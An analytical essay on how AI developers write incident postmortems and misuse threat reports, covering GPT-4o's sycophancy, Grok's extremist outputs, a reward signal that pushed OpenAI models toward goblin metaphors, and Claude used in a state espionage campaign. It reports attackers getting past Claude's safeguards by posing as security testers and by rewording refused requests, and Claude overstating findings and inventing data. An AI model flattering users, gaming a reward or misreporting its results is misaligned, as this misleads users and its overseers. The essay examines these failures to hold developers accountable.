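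The rollback also fixed less than OpenAI's account suggested. OpenAI said that users were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. That version, called GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentioned that GG was sycophantic too. Secrecy can't explain the omission, since Altman's remark was public, but mentioning it would have undercut OpenAI's account of a bad update that it had caught and removed.

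OpenAI had also received warnings before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The previous autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. In the post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus. It mentioned ongoing research on emotional reliance, which wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks, but it gave no findings and left out the March emails. The emails fit Dye's model of disclosure well, since outsiders didn't know that OpenAI had received them.

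OpenAI limited its postmortem to one update, so it could explain that update quite fully and still leave out the broader problem. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Times didn't attribute these cases to HH, which was the default for only a few days. GPT-4o remained available much longer. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after they protested, and withdrew it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's stated reason was declining traffic. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

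### The posts in court

Plaintiffs' lawyers have since used OpenAI's candour against it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states that OpenAI "later admitted" that GPT-4o gave overly supportive but disingenuous answers. The wording comes from OpenAI's short first post, where the preceding sentence limited the admission to "this update". The lawyers quote it without that limit, as evidence about GPT-4o generally. A company lawyer who reads this complaint will probably want the next postmortem to be vaguer.

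The number of such cases is growing. According to the National Law Review, a California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026 (The Decoder counts thirteen). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did too little to test the effects of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". Eight more states sued in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they claim OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it. No court has established these allegations.

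The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further and calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to manipulate users into longer conversations. OpenAI describes it as an accident. The employees' account falls between the two. They say the company wanted people to return and chose a version that brought them back, but nobody in the Times investigation describes a plan to make ChatGPT flatter users.

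Florida's evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right. In its paragraph on sycophancy, the state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That shows how ChatGPT behaved, but not what OpenAI intended. The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* shows that this allegation concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, so it isn't evidence about who approved HH eleven months later.

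## How do other companies' postmortems compare?

OpenAI's long post on GPT-4o gave a cause and a timeline but no test scores. Google's detailed published guidance on what a postmortem should contain offers one way to judge the post.

### What engineers expect

*Postmortem Culture* is a chapter in Google's first book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for keeping large online services running. Google expects a postmortem to record the incident's impact and causes, what staff did to end it, and the planned repairs. It recommends deciding in advance which incidents call for a postmortem. Common triggers are lost data, noticeably worse service for users, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem.

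Google's *Example Postmortem* applies the format to an invented outage. Someone finds a new Shakespeare sonnet, people rush to look it up, and a Shakespeare search engine goes down for 66 minutes, losing an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The root cause is the surge in traffic combined with a bug that ties up computing resources whenever a search term doesn't occur in Shakespeare. The postmortem also records how the outage was detected, what happened almost minute by minute, and who will make each repair. One heading, "Where we got lucky", is for near misses.

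In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google contrasts a bad postmortem with a good one. The only number in the bad one is how long the problem lasted, and Google would rather have an informed estimate than no figure. The bad one also includes promises to "improve" things without a way to measure the improvement, blames colleagues by name and was published four months late. The good one came out less than a week after the incident closed.

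Google wrote these rules mainly for internal postmortems, although it suggests sharing them widely, "perhaps even with your customers". A public version can reasonably omit the names of the engineers responsible for repairs. A company can also write a thorough postmortem and never publish it, so if Google or Meta said nothing publicly about a fault in one of its models, that wouldn't show it had failed to investigate.

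### Anthropic's three bugs

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, the first bug sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long documents, which made the answers worse. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

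The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how Claude chose its words. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and picks from the likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and on some configurations this method could drop the most likely one. If a model gave "Paris" a 95% chance of completing a sentence about the capital of France and the method dropped "Paris", the model would have to choose among the wrong cities. Anthropic had patched a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its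 engineers removed the patch because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but the patch had been hiding this bug.

Anthropic reported that the first bug sent at least one message to the wrong kind of server for about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The 30% figure is consistent with the 16% figure because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of requests. If each message had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having it happen at least once. In practice the misrouted messages clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

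For the other two bugs, Anthropic listed the models and dates but not the share of requests or users affected. It also didn't say how much worse the answers were. It gave the release date for the third bug as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. But it published code that reproduces the bug, which is better evidence than OpenAI or xAI gave for their explanations in 2025.

Anthropic gave several reasons for taking so long to find the bugs:

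- The early complaints looked like the normal run of user feedback.
- Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.
- Nobody connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

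Most of these reasons are unflattering to the company, which makes them easier to believe. The exception is the privacy rules, which make the company look good, and outsiders can't tell how much those rules slowed the investigation.

The postmortem also corrected an impression left by Anthropic's status notice of 9 September. The notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, said that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August. At the worst point, the bug affected nearly one request in six. Status notices often contain even less detail. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI at first listed three affected components and said only that it was investigating.

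### xAI's two explanations of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the social network X, where users can summon its chatbot Grok by tagging it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement. According to xAI, at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had bypassed the company's review process.

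xAI didn't publish the added instruction or say how the person had got around the review. It didn't say when the problem ended either, though heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that it lasted a few hours. Google's guidance would excuse xAI for not naming the person, but explaining how the review failed is the main purpose of a blameless postmortem. Three months earlier, Grok had briefly censored some sources, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too. After a second such incident, the review process needed more explaining than the culprit did.

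The statement may also have understated what the change did. Grok later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI attributed that answer to the same change.

xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders could verify only the last of these. It was a real gain in openness, although publishing the prompts from then on doesn't reveal what someone had inserted on 14 May.

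On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late that Friday and explained much more than it had in May. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the main points, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the whole explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds the Grok bot had accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions. These included telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. After running experiments, xAI concluded that three lines in the instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing.

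The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, roughly 16 hours after the update. It said it had deleted the instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the offensive posts to confirm the fix. But it didn't say how many of these posts there were, how many people saw them, why obsolete code had come back into use, or why the bot stayed on until mid-afternoon although staff had noticed the problem that morning.

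Critics mainly doubted that instructions alone could have caused this. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't believe that one line in the prompt could have done it, and was confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. He suspected that xAI's training of the model had also contributed. He quoted another observer who had noticed a larger prompt change two days earlier, which removed warnings about trusting X posts and web search results. Mowshowitz wrote before xAI published its explanation, so he was responding to a line that other users had found, not to the full set of instructions. Still, xAI's explanation doesn't mention the earlier prompt change.

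xAI's own first statement had also pointed towards training. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it was "training only truth-seeking" and could quickly "update the model". A few days later xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The company may simply have learned more in between. Outsiders can read the instructions it published, but they can't run them on the exact system that was live on 8 July, so they can't rule out a contribution from training.

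### Two postmortems from April 2026

By April 2026, users were complaining about Claude Code, and a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic again found three causes, which it described on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| What Anthropic changed | Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
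| Lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long Claude thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Answers came faster, but users found them less intelligent |
| Cleared Claude's earlier reasoning when a user returned after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
| Told Claude to keep its messages short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test |

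Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster, and it chose speed, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". It explained its reasoning well but didn't publish the test results behind "slightly". In the same post, it said it never intentionally degrades its models. This is defensible, since the model itself hadn't changed and a notice in the product had explained the new setting, but Anthropic had still knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers by default.

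Anthropic didn't say what share of users or requests each of the three problems affected, so this postmortem is weaker on impact than the one from 2025. Anthropic also didn't say whether it had kept its September 2025 promises to build more sensitive tests and continuously check live systems. In 2026, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new faults were in Claude Code rather than in the systems that run the model, so the earlier repairs may have worked as intended, but readers can't tell. Google wants engineers to track each repair until it is finished to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

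One user quoted by Fortune accused Anthropic of having "gaslit" customers until the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic published its postmortem three days after the last repair, which is quick by Google's standard. But it had reversed the change to the effort setting more than two weeks earlier, and an interim explanation might have prevented some of that anger.

Six days later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a postmortem of a training fault that had led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out at about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

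The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the signal tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI suggested that this happened because it used some of the model's own answers as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit. The company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it also added an instruction about goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. Outsiders had seen that instruction by 28 April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI published its account on 29 April.

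### Are infrastructure faults explained more fully?

| Field | Anthropic, Sept 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | By day | Start only | Start and end, by the hour or better | By day | Mostly by model release |
| Impact | Shares for one bug of three | Blank | Duration only | One test score | Relative rates, no totals |
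| Root cause | Full | Wording withheld | Instructions published; return of old code unexplained | Full | Reward signal found; why it favoured goblins unexplained |
| Contributing causes | Traffic change, removed patch | Bypassed review, no details | Extremist posts in the thread | Other prompt changes; experiments that hid a bug | Reuse of the model's answers in training |
| Detection | Full, including delays | Blank | "Observed" that morning | Full, including delays | User and staff reports |
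| Corrective actions | Fairly specific | Three, one easy to check | Mostly general | Specific | Specific |
| Avoids blaming individuals | Yes | No, though unnamed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most complete explanation in the table concerns infrastructure. This is unsurprising, because an infrastructure bug usually has a starting date and a piece of code that engineers can test. Explaining it also reveals little about how the company trains its models, and admitting to a server bug is less embarrassing than admitting to a bad decision.

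OpenAI's goblin postmortem shows that a company can explain a training fault with figures and a tested cause. As with GPT-4o's flattery, a reward signal had encouraged something OpenAI didn't intend, but OpenAI published no comparable measurements for GPT-4o. Legal caution may be part of the reason, since the goblins were unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but OpenAI also had months to study them and only days to explain the flattery. Anthropic's account of its effort setting also explains a bad decision, although Anthropic withheld the test results readers would need to judge how bad the decision was.

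These are only a few cases, and the companies chose which ones to publish and how to classify each fault. xAI attributed the July incident to code outside the model, which would make it an infrastructure fault. If Mowshowitz was right about training, it was at least partly a training fault, and xAI explained only the less embarrassing part of the cause.

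## What is in a misuse threat report, and how is it made?

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and the stray Thai words in Claude's answers before either company explained them. But developers often learn of misuse before the public does. People who misuse a model try not to draw attention, so the public may hear of a case only when the developer writes it up.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows how they work. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station.

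Anthropic learned of this user from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic also finds cases through automated detection tools, its own enforcement staff and public sources. Rivals help too, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation described in the same report.

The investigators then reviewed the user's requests. The user had told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the station's stories and to remove anything that made the text look machine-written. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The people running the operation scored staff articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire.

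Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation with roots in Wagner. Anthropic's sources believe that Russian foreign intelligence took control of Politology in late 2023. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Attribution is often less certain. In a case about recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, Anthropic had only "low confidence" that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it.

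Anthropic removed the account used in the Bangui operation and built automated detection of similar behaviour. It doesn't say when the tip arrived or when it removed the account, so readers can't tell how long the station used Claude. A ban may also fail to keep a user out. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind that operation to try again.

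### What the developer can see

Anthropic's investigators can draw on a user's prompts and files, Claude's replies, and account data such as the phone number used to register. Users can reveal a surprising amount in this material. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but told Claude who they worked for. The Bangladeshi user's program was named "fake_news_3.py".

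Anthropic may also see an operation before anyone else does. An AI developer may see someone choosing targets and writing propaganda, while a social network usually notices it once the posts are circulating.

But Anthropic says that it can't see what happens once an operation is live. To find out, it has to search the web or ask other companies. OpenAI has the same problem. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI found that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT on a letter to a US senator, but couldn't confirm that anyone had sent it.

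Anthropic's September report sometimes blurs this boundary. Its summary of trends mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But the case study, about an operation Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, says only that the user intended two people to deliver the testimony, and that Anthropic can't confirm whether it reached its audience.

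The developer also can't see what a user does after switching to another company's model. The Bangladeshi user had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, but Claude can't generate images, so another company's model probably made them. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer may leave no record with any developer. When someone uses stolen access, the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. One French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access for a month.

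Some customers now share less with Anthropic. On 23 November 2026, the company opened a test version of a monitoring system for businesses that keep their prompts and Claude's replies in their own storage. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews any suspicious conversations, while Anthropic receives only data about the monitoring. This is good for customers' privacy, but Anthropic's investigators will depend on the customers to tell them what happened.

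### How the companies lay out a case

OpenAI has often divided a case study into the actor (who did it), the behaviour (what they did) and the impact, sometimes with another heading for what the model produced. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI also sorted some activity into standard categories of tactics, techniques and procedures. For example, it put the automated writing of fake résumés under "LLM Supported Social Engineering". Microsoft had proposed such categories in February 2024.

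OpenAI gives many operations jokey names, such as "Sneer Review". Anthropic numbers its groups and calls them *Generative Threat Groups*, or GTGs, so the Bangui case is GTG-04001. Microsoft names hacking groups after weather, with "Blizzard" for Russia and "Typhoon" for China. These labels make it easier to follow a group from one report to the next, but each company uses its own. In its main Russian espionage case, Anthropic helps readers match the labels by saying that its attribution is consistent with public reporting on the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

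Google's threat report of January 2025 was organised more like a survey. It grouped state-backed users of Google's Gemini model by country and described which stages of an attack they wanted help with. This gives a better idea of how Iranian hackers, for example, generally used Gemini, but makes it harder to follow one operation from beginning to end. Microsoft can also see attacks from the victim's side, because it runs email and cloud services for many organisations. In July 2026 it described a method of infecting hotel guests' devices, and two months later Anthropic described how a Claude user had used the same method.

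In its cyber cases, Anthropic also tries to judge *uplift*, or how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, criminals in one breach went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another group took data from roughly 200 organisations by breaking into one software provider, which might be an example of scale. Anthropic doesn't define depth, but it seems to mean how far an attacker can get into a system or a technical subject.

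All of these figures describe attacks carried out with AI. Measuring uplift, the difference AI made, would also require knowing how the same people would have done without it. For that, Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgment rather than a measurement. They judged that such campaigns "would have required many skilled operators" a year earlier, which may well be right.

### The Breakout Scale

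OpenAI and Anthropic both use the *Breakout Scale* to rank influence operations by how far their content travelled. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, published the scale in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) notes that he used to lead threat intelligence at Meta. That may be one reason AI companies' reports on propaganda look so much like those of social networks.

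| Category | Roughly what it means | Example | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of political tweets in Kenya | Anthropic |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one, without spreading further | About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | Propaganda by three Iranian institutions | Anthropic |
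| 4 | News media carry it | Iranian articles under invented bylines | OpenAI |
| 5 | Politicians or celebrities take it up | A Russian operation in Latin America | OpenAI |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None in either company's latest report | |

The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or how much the AI contributed, so an operation can score highly for work people did without the AI.

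The ratings also depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation in Category 2 because the operation had used several platforms and there was no evidence that it had reached authentic communities. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3, although it had found that operation's videos on several platforms and had no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The difference between the two is hard to see. Anthropic gave no rating to its case about Russian state media, even though it says that the widest genuine reach came through state broadcasters.

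Outsiders can check the rating better than most other parts of a threat report, because the rating depends on what happened in public. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, mainly because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI acknowledged this in a 2025 report.

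### From state hackers to single cases

The series began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports on five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five propaganda operations. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

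The reports then became broader and more regular. The June 2025 edition covered ten operations from the previous three months, including a recruitment scam linked to Cambodia and a spam campaign by a marketing company in the Philippines. By October 2025, OpenAI's running total had passed 40 networks. Another collection, published in February 2026, ranged from romance scams to Chinese influence operations.

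Journalists can follow up on OpenAI's later, single-topic reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, covered only accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

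Anthropic has gone the other way, from a report on one espionage campaign in November 2025 to the long collection of September 2026.

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published a note on *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers, in this case without permission. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over such attempts. The note isn't really a case study, and it includes test results for OpenAI's new defences, which threat reports rarely do.

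### Anthropic's seven areas of harm

Anthropic's September report covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. For several cases, the report lists the attackers' technical traces, known as *indicators of compromise*.

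The cyber cases are the most alarming. In the Russian espionage case, AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software and rewrote it until the products no longer did. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 European targets, mostly political parties and organisations connected to them, and built a site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. The surveillance section describes a single consultant who used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of Mali's mobile networks.

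Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found. That choice is sensible in a warning to other developers, who don't need another description of an ordinary scam. But cases chosen this way can show only that something has happened, and are weak evidence of how often. Anthropic also makes a broader claim, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One hacktivist with 14 victims is good evidence that a lone attacker can carry out such attacks, but he may have been unusually skilled.

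Press coverage can make the cases sound even simpler. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "two Chinese undergraduates" who ran an automated search for security flaws. Anthropic wrote that two of the operators were undergraduates and that a team ran several lines of work in parallel. A team that includes two students is weaker evidence than two students on their own that attackers no longer need manpower or experience.

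Anthropic also says that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. It points to Mythos's safeguards against harmful cyber work. Those safeguards may have helped, but it's also possible that fewer people had access to these models or that Anthropic hadn't yet caught those who misused them.

### OpenAI's first Category 5

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) calls its Russian case "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its unwitting local staff apparently wrote most of its original material themselves.

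The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Some of these reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre and weren't just watching it. OpenAI didn't name a Russian agency, but 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article relaying NBC News, says that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. These questions don't prove that the operators worked for Politology, which Anthropic connected to the radio station in Bangui.

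OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 because there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains the main example:

1. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews.
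2. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place.
3. A Polish news report then covered it.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who had professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

Anyone can check the last three steps. The first step, which makes this a Russian operation rather than just a strange school event, comes from the operators' own account. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for things they hadn't done, and had even asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim. OpenAI may have had other evidence for the Peruvian story, and it did investigate the campaigns' impact, but this example is weaker if the operators were boasting.

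Similar doubts apply to a fake recording about cutting off the water supply in La Paz. 24 Chasa says that the group spread it and that Bolivia's government had to issue a denial. But CNA lists fake recordings in Bolivia among the activities that the operators described in their reports, and adds that OpenAI couldn't corroborate all of the operators' claims.

Even if OpenAI's rating is right, the jump from Category 2 in May 2024 to Category 5 in October 2026 doesn't show that AI has made propaganda more effective. The Russians used AI to make fakes, but OpenAI said this was a minority of the work. A person pretending to be an education official could have fooled a school without ChatGPT.

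The operators in the Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT for more of their work. Acento's *OpenAI detecta red de periodistas falsos* (2026) describes how they used it to polish articles, adapt them to different outlets' editorial requirements and write the emails offering them. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives the articles a Category 4 rating and the operation's social media comments, which few people engaged with, a Category 2. Splitting the rating is a good idea, because a single Category 4 rating would have made the comments look much more successful than they were.

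Some of the evidence against the supposed American journalists was public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed one of their accounts in Iran. That account now appears to be suspended, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's screenshot.

### What outsiders couldn't have found

A patient researcher could have found the Iranian articles and perhaps noticed that their authors didn't exist. But without access to the ChatGPT accounts, it would have been much harder to show that one operation had written and pitched all of them, or to learn how the operators described their success to their bosses. OpenAI says the operators used a deceptive calculation to measure their reach on social media.

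These internal documents are probably the most valuable thing in the threat reports, but people write them to please a superior or a client, so investigators need to compare them with what they can observe elsewhere. OpenAI did this in its June 2025 report with Sneer Review, a Chinese operation. The operators had used ChatGPT to write a performance review that explained how they ran the network, and the accounts' behaviour on social media closely matched that description.

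Only the developer can report attempts that failed. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says none worked. The company also reports some of Claude's refusals. These accounts make its safeguards look good, and no outsider can check them, but Anthropic often also reports how users worked around Claude's objections. In Bangui, a user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording and carried on.

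## Could outsiders check Anthropic's 2025 espionage report?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a hacking campaign that it attributed to the Chinese state. Within days, security specialists complained that they had no way to tell whether the report was right. Outsiders can check at least part of a threat report on propaganda, which has to appear in public to work, but hackers leave most of their traces on their victims' computers, where other people can't look.

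### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company labelled GTG-1002. Its operators chose a target, and a program they had built split the attack into small technical jobs for copies of Claude Code. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators pretended to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it.

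Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group, and in a shorter post the same day said it had "high confidence" in this. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it had "validated a handful of successful intrusions". Some press coverage did not distinguish the targets from the successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

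The report's best-known claim is that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the group's "tactical operations" independently. Anthropic said it based this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it didn't say whether it had counted hours, requests, completed tasks or something else.

The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the total time was therefore between 86% and 99%, which roughly fits the claim. But the few minutes a person spends deciding whether to break into a ministry may matter more than the hours Claude spends scanning.

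The shorter post also changed the claim, from 80–90% of tactical work to 80–90% of "the campaign". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the program that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. If the campaign includes that work, Claude's share of the campaign should be lower than its share of the tactical work. Klein also estimated that the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That estimate is perhaps more useful than the percentage, though both are judgments.

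A day after publishing the shorter post, Anthropic changed its claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was therefore hundreds of times too high. A person at a keyboard can't make several requests a second, but a simple script can. The speed is good evidence that the attack was automated, but weak evidence of how much Claude decided for itself.

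Anthropic also disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and "occasionally" made data up. In the shorter post, Anthropic dropped "frequently" and kept only "occasionally." Claude told the hackers that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. Its own reports of success would therefore be poor evidence for the count of successful intrusions. The word "validated" suggests that Anthropic had better evidence, perhaps confirmation from the victims, but the company didn't say what.

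### What a defender does with indicators

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the address of a server the attackers used or the *hash* of a malicious file (a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost never matches another file's). A company that has these indicators can search its network records for the addresses and its computers for the files. A match suggests that the same attackers have been there. Finding no match is less informative, since the attackers may have used other servers.

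In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) compares Anthropic's report with a joint warning by the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts about Chinese state-sponsored espionage. The agencies included detailed indicators. Murray writes that Anthropic didn't, so other organisations can't tell whether GTG-1002 attacked them too.

Published indicators also let other investigators check a report and add to it. The security firm Stormshield started from indicators that Elastic Security Labs had published about MIMICRAT, a program that gives hackers remote control of a computer. Stormshield found that the campaign was still running in March 2026 and collected more indicators.

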